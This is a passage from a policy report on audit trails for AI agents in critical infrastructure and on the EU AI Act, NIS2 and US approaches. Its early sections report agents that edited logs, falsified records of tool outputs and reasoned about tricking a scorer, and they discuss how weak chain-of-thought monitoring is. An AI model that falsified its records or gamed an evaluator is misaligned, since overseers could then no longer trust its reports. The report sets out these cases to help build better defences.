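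The evidence supports the advice to keep logs out of agents' reach. Some agents edited log files in their own environments, but the investigators saw no sign that any had altered the transcripts OpenAI held elsewhere. Those transcripts were still not entirely accurate, because in at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had falsified some records of what their tools did. In one, a command should have paused and printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests like this one, but could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

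A log can therefore be safe from editing and still contain false information. The agencies advise using several independent monitoring systems and checking agents' reports against system logs, which can expose false entries. If an agent's transcript lists a file as read but the file server recorded a deletion, an investigator knows to distrust the transcript.

The guidance would have been less useful to Services Australia because it is for organisations that build or run agents, and this agent belonged to somebody else. The advice on monitoring might have helped OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner, but Services Australia needed good logs of its own website and someone to read its security inbox more than once a day.

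### What an agent's audit trail should hold

Suppose a waterworks uses agents to schedule maintenance. An engineer, Nair, asks a planning agent to deal with overdue inspections, which passes one job to a scheduling agent. The table shows one record from the audit trail.

| Part of the record | Sample entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 4,817, 12 November 2026, 14:06:09 UTC | The order of events, and whether a record is missing |
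| Identity | Scheduling agent 7, with its own certificate; model version 5.2 | Which agent and which model acted |
| Delegated authority | From Nair to planning agent 2 to scheduling agent 7; may change work orders; expires at 18:00 UTC | Who granted the permission, and its limits |
| Instructions | "Schedule the overdue inspection of pump 3"; file 4817-A holds the full text the model received | Whether the agent did what Nair asked |
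| Tool call and result | Take pump 3 out of service on 13 November, 02:00 to 04:00 UTC; accepted | What the agent did |
| Approval | Silva approved this exact change at 14:05:41, eight seconds after it appeared | Who agreed, and to what |
| Outside confirmation | The work-order system logged the same change by agent 7 at 14:06:10 | Whether the agent's record is true |
| Seal | Hash of record 4,816 | Whether someone altered an earlier record |

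If the water pressure drops that night because pump 2 was already out for repair, the auditor can open file 4817-A and see whether the agent had the list of repairs. If it did, the agent overlooked the repair. If it didn't, whoever connected the agent to the company's systems failed to include a list it needed. The auditor would also want to ask Silva whether eight seconds was enough to check the request.

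The audit trail should include refused requests as well as successful ones. An agent that tries three times to open a valve it has no authority over has done no harm yet, but the engineers should know about it. The trail should also list every outside system the agent contacts, so that if the agent enters someone else's website, the operator can tell the owner exactly when and where.

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes record 4,816 will leave a mismatch in record 4,817. An intruder with control of the whole trail could recalculate every later hash and remove the mismatch. The waterworks should send each record immediately to separate storage that accepts new records but no changes. Someone other than the agents' administrators should run that storage. The agents need permission to send records there, but not to edit or delete them.

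Keeping every word an agent reads would soon fill that storage. The waterworks could keep the short record of every action for years, and the full text only for actions that need approval or that the system refuses. It would then risk losing the full text of an action that looked harmless at the time but may turn out to matter. Keeping all the full texts for the first few months would reduce that risk, and would have covered the delay in the Medicare case.

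### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text appears to give the agent's reasons, though it may not be the best record of what happened. In the Hugging Face case, it was the main evidence of why the agents acted as they did, which a list of commands could not have shown.

But the model's written reasoning may be false. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, and they reasoned at length about this. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have described a feature of the test that didn't exist. Likewise, an agent at the waterworks might write that it has confirmed that pump 2 is running when it has only read last week's schedule. Its tool-call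 log would show that it never queried the pump.

The reasoning can also leave things out. The agents wrote openly about wanting to trick the scorer and didn't seem to disguise their thoughts. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which gives models little incentive to make them look good. If so, the openness depends on a training choice that another developer might not make and that an operator can't check from outside.

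When the tool records were falsified, however, the transcript was wrong about what a tool had done, while the agent openly discussed the successful fake in its reasoning. A record of actions is stronger evidence than reasoning only if it comes from a system the agent can't control, such as the pump controller or the work-order system. An investigator should use the reasoning to find things worth checking, then look for confirmation in those systems' logs.

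OpenAI's response to the incident includes more monitoring of its models' chains of thought. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked whether such monitoring would still be sensible in a year, given how much text there is to read and how hard some of it is to follow. Another found the agents' reasoning less readable than before but still readable enough, and suggested that developers could train models to write more clearly. They acknowledged the well-known objection that a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide bad intentions rather than lose them.

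A third commenter worried that no single transcript would reveal harmful coordination between agents. The waterworks could have this problem on a small scale. One agent might postpone the inspection of pump 3 and another might lend pump 2's spare parts to a different site, each for sensible reasons. Only someone who reads both records would see that the station has no working backup.

Most operators won't have access to the model's reasoning. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to thirty word-for-word extracts in their report and had them paraphrase others. A utility that rents a model has much less influence than METR or Redwood over what it is allowed to see, so its audit trail should work without the model's reasoning.

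## The EU AI Act's rules for AI in critical infrastructure

An operator usually has to negotiate with a vendor for logs and test results, and a small operator may not get them. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require vendors of some AI systems to supply part of this information. Most of the duties in the Act, which the EU published in July 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A waterworks that builds and uses its own dosing model is both provider and deployer.

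### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public telecommunications networks. Point 2 does not include hospitals or banks, but other parts of the Act cover some of their AI, such as medical devices and credit scoring. The Digital Operational Resilience Act covers banks' technology suppliers.

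The EU rewrote its definition of a safety component in 2026. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only make a service more efficient or convenient don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the failure test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

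The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the definition. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its operator is a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same dosing model could therefore be high-risk at a city's waterworks but not at a small town's, although a wrong dose would be just as harmful to the people who drink the water. Operators need not tell vendors whether they are critical entities, because they can ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents either way. The small town could do the same.

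Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This exclusion fits poorly with how attacks on infrastructure work, because an intruder that a detection system misses may go on to change the chlorine dose at a water plant. The EU regulates operators' cybersecurity mainly through the NIS2 Directive.

### Three systems at one water utility

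Suppose a city's waterworks, which is a critical entity, uses AI to set chlorine doses, detect intruders on its network and predict pump failures.

| System | Probable classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing model | High-risk, because a wrong dose could make people ill | A separate guard that blocks dangerous doses |
| Intrusion detector | Not high-risk, because it serves only cybersecurity | The power to disconnect pumps or their controllers |
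| Maintenance predictor | Not high-risk, because other safeguards work without it | A decision to stop routine inspections and rely on the predictions |

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, lists an AI pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk but doesn't mention chlorine dosing. A model that controls chlorine dosing is probably high-risk too, because chlorine is used to prevent disease and the amended Act includes any system whose failure would endanger health. A vendor could make a weak argument that its model is ordinary process control by citing recital 55, which describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without.

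A guard makes it less certain that the dosing model counts as high-risk. In the Commission's examples, a model that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions. A waterworks whose guard stops every dangerous dose could similarly argue that a failure of the dosing model would endanger nobody. If regulators agreed, the safer design would leave the waterworks with no legal claim to the vendor's logs and instructions. It would still need the logs to investigate the doses the guard stopped, so its contract should require the vendor to provide them.

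The intrusion detector closely resembles another of the Commission's examples, a tool that monitors an energy company's network and alerts security staff. That tool works independently of the systems that control the grid. If the waterworks allowed its detector to disconnect a pump controller, a false alarm could stop the water supply. A vendor could still cite recital 55, but EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. The article on failures that endanger health has no exception for cybersecurity.

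Maintenance prediction is the least clear of the three. The Commission's examples exclude it for roads and gas pipelines, where other safeguards keep working. But McCann FitzGerald lists six safety functions in the draft, including detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if ignored. The waterworks' predictor is probably outside the high-risk class while engineers still inspect the pumps every month. It might enter the class if the utility cut inspections, even if the software stayed the same.

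Some examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. The Commission treats a system that detects anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in the same kind of data for staff to check, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A vendor could plausibly describe the same product either way. Under the draft, adding a human decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* and other law firm notes treat the draft as the likely approach of national authorities.

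### What the vendor must document and log

A provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. For the dosing model, the documentation must cover the design, the training data and its sources, the tests and their results, the security measures, and later changes. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler form.

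The waterworks has no general right to see this documentation. It gets instructions for use, which must state the model's purpose, accuracy and known limits, how people should supervise it, and how to collect and interpret its logs. If the instructions give the range of turbidity in which the vendor tested the model, for example, engineers can set an alarm for water muddier than that.

The system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system. The Act lists what each record must contain for remote biometric identification, but not for infrastructure. A vendor could therefore log every dose but omit the model version, and the waterworks might then be unable to tell whether an update had caused the low doses.

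Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have covered the delay in the Medicare case. But a waterworks needs last autumn's logs to check whether its dosing model behaves this way every autumn, so it should keep logs for at least a year.

High-risk systems must withstand faults and attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Under the 2026 amendments, a system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

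The amendments also require that if the dosing model's vendor uses another company's AI model, the two companies agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking this rule. The agreement directly helps the vendor rather than the waterworks, but the vendor can no longer use a supplier's refusal to explain its product as an excuse.

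An operator can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the waterworks started using its maintenance predictor to decide whether a pump may keep running at high pressure, it would take on the provider's duties, and the original vendor would have to hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt from these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably include this restriction in their terms, so engineers should read them before repurposing the software.

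### What the operator must do, and who checks

The waterworks must use the dosing model according to its instructions, monitor it, and assign trained people with enough authority to supervise it. The waterworks, not the vendor, is responsible for the data it feeds the model, including readings from a broken turbidity sensor. If the waterworks has reason to think the model is dangerous, it must stop using the model and tell the vendor and the authorities.

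For infrastructure, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms to the Act. No outside body has to approve the model before the provider sells it. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments, the annex listing the work of "notified bodies", the outside assessors, includes only biometric systems from Annex III. The Act therefore makes a dosing model easier to audit but doesn't require an independent audit.

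National authorities can investigate afterwards by demanding the documentation and data and, if those and their own tests are not enough, the source code. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the amendments leave infrastructure systems to national authorities even when the same developer built both. Providers register infrastructure systems nationally instead of in the main EU database. This makes it harder for attackers to learn which products protect the water supply, but also for researchers to find out how common those products are.

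Two of the Act's safeguards do not apply to the infrastructure systems in point 2. One requires public bodies and some other deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. The other gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. Exempting infrastructure makes some sense for water, because a wrong chlorine dose affects everyone on the same pipe, but less for traffic. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that gives some road users priority at traffic lights. If it always made one neighbourhood wait longer, residents would have no right under the Act to an explanation.

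### When a person can intervene in time

The Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice when the system goes wrong, override it and stop it. But it does not set a time within which they must be able to act.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight for AI in infrastructure. It is mostly about robots and other AI in physical equipment, and it concentrates on which mode suits which job. This report adds the last column, which shows when a person could make a difference.

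| Oversight mode | What the person does | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | When the person can make a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Takes no part in routine operation | Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds | When setting limits beforehand, or reading logs afterwards |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | During operation, if harm develops slowly |
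| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | Restoring or rearranging a service | Before each action, with enough time and information |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and points at which to escalate | Crises and large-scale failures | Before a crisis, and whenever it reaches one of those points |

The label alone doesn't show whether oversight works. Suppose the dosing model suddenly halves the dose at the city's waterworks. Treated water spends an hour in a tank before it leaves for people's homes. A chlorine meter raises an alarm after 15 minutes. An engineer on site notices within five minutes, spends 15 minutes ruling out a faulty meter, and takes another five to switch to the conventional formula. She has taken over after

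15 + 5 + 15 + 5 = 40 minutes,

which leaves her 20 minutes to treat the water already in the tank or stop it from leaving.

At an unstaffed site, the engineer has to drive for 45 minutes after the alarm:

15 + 45 + 15 + 5 = 80 minutes.

Water with too little chlorine has now been leaving the tank for 20 minutes. Both sites have the same model, the same stop button and a human on the loop, but only the engineer at the staffed site can prevent harm. The other site could give the engineer secure remote control, or let a guard switch to the formula automatically.

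Some decisions on an electricity grid must be made within milliseconds, too fast for a person to react. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the AI Act doesn't ban fully automated operation, and that oversight can include limits that the system cannot override. A person can still stop the system from making further decisions, but can control the current one only by having set those limits in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen also point to international technical work on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI, the same approach as Bloomfield and Rushby's guards.

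If an engineer must approve each action before it happens, she doesn't have to rush to stop it, but this works only if the plant can safely wait for her decision. She must also review the action carefully, and analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often missed attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. The log will record her approval whether or not she understood the change.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes as conditions change. The switch is probably the hardest moment. They observe that AI is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, and that stress, information overload and bias impair human judgement in a crisis. An engineer who has watched a model run smoothly for a year may therefore have to take over when the model is least reliable and their own judgement is impaired. They recommend simulations, exercises and operating experience, but their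 framework draws on earlier literature and they do not test it. An operator could start by timing a takeover at night with usual staffing.

### The delay to December 2027

The rules for infrastructure were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The duties for Annex III systems, including the chlorine model, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

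The main argument for the delay is that vendors lacked technical standards showing them how to comply. A vendor that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legal 500 adds that countries were also slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Without standards or regulators to consult, vendors might have built logging systems in 2026 and then had to rebuild them a year later.

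CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like voluntary certificates for AI management, it covers how a vendor organises its work. European Parliament Research reports that the other standards were still in development that month, so vendors do not yet have a harmonised standard for logging.

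The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are also unfinished. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted the final text. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, says the Commission aims to adopt it by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not bind the courts. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* remarks on the odd timing of the draft, which gave industry the detailed guidance it had requested in the same week that the deadlines moved.

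The delay is hardest to justify for logs. A vendor doesn't need a harmonised standard to record the time, input, output and model version, and the cyber security agencies had already recommended logging inputs and outputs in December 2025. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so companies can comply without one. The EU could have postponed the requirements that are hard to measure, such as robustness, and started the logging rules on time.

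The delay will also last longer than 16 months for many systems. The Act covers high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the waterworks installs a dosing model in November 2027 and uses it unchanged for 15 years, the Act's high-risk rules might not apply to it until 2042. However, systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many European waterworks belong to cities, so a utility needs to find out whether it counts as a public authority.

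According to Legal 500, the law's recitals apply this exemption by type and model, which could encourage vendors to release products shortly before the deadline. The exemption could also discourage them from redesigning an old product with poor logs, because the redesign would bring it under the Act. An operator that buys before December 2027 should have the contract require high-risk compliance by a set date.

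The new dates are fixed, so if the standards bodies miss another deadline, vendors will have to comply without the standards or persuade the EU to change the law again.

### What NIS2 adds

The NIS2 Directive, which the EU adopted in 2022, covers the cybersecurity of organisations in energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and other sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or with annual turnover and assets above €10 million, and to critical entities of any size. It regulates the operator's security as a whole, including security tools that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Each country puts the directive into its own law, so some details differ.

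Operators must manage their cyber risks in proportion to the danger. Among other things, they need procedures for handling incidents, continuing to operate, and securing their supply chains. They must consider each direct supplier's weaknesses and security practices. They must also assess whether their own security measures work. For its intrusion detector, the waterworks would need much better evidence than the vendor's brochure, such as the results of staged attacks.

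Under NIS2, the board must approve and oversee the operator's cybersecurity measures, and its members must take training. EU countries must ensure that board members can be held liable for breaches of the rules. If the waterworks' board approves an AI tool that closes alerts, its members should be able to ask how many real attacks the tool dismissed in testing. The duty addresses a weakness that Slay found in Australia, where boards commonly vouch for their own risk programmes. However, a training course may not teach a director to recognise a bad test.

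Authorities can inspect the most important operators, order independent security audits and ask for evidence that policies work in practice. These operators face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Operators must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. An operator will have difficulty meeting the first two deadlines if the only useful logs belong to a vendor that takes a week to respond.

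NIS2 makes the waterworks responsible for choosing and supervising its suppliers, but it doesn't give the waterworks a right to those logs or require the maker of an intrusion detector to record or explain the model's decisions. The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap. From 11 December 2027, when its main requirements start to apply, makers of intrusion detectors will need an outside assessment of their products' security, which the AI Act does not require for the model that doses the water. The assessor will check how well the detector resists attackers, but won't measure how many attacks it would catch on this waterworks' network.

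### The largely voluntary American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure. Its December 2025 guidance on AI in OT is voluntary, and Illinois's audits concern the largest AI developers and catastrophic risks. Some sectors, such as electricity, have binding security rules that apply whether or not a system uses AI. A 2018 law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computer systems, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but it doesn't require them to keep an AI model's logs.

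In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. An advisory board that included the heads of several large AI companies helped develop it. The framework divided voluntary responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, operators, civil society and government. For example, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and operators would account for AI in their cybersecurity, monitor how the systems performed and tell the public how they used them.

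The framework soon lost its political backing. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the advisory board on 20 January 2025, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees within days. The framework was never binding, so nobody had to repeal it. It is now mainly of historical interest, though an operator can still use its division of responsibilities when drafting a contract.

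Sharma and Pursiainen compare the EU's 144-page Act with a 22-page US national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum relies mainly on human judgement, supported by central testing. The two documents differ in style, but the memorandum was written for federal agencies working on national security, not for a city's water department.

The American approach can adapt faster. The US agencies and their partners published advice on AI agents in May 2026, while European vendors were waiting for standards that the Commission had requested three years earlier. But a vendor can ignore the advice if its customers have little bargaining power.

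European rules may still help a small American waterworks. A vendor that sells the same dosing model in both markets will have to write instructions and build logging for its European customers, and it should be able to provide both to an American customer at little extra cost. The waterworks will have no legal right to them, but it can at least ask for documents that already exist.
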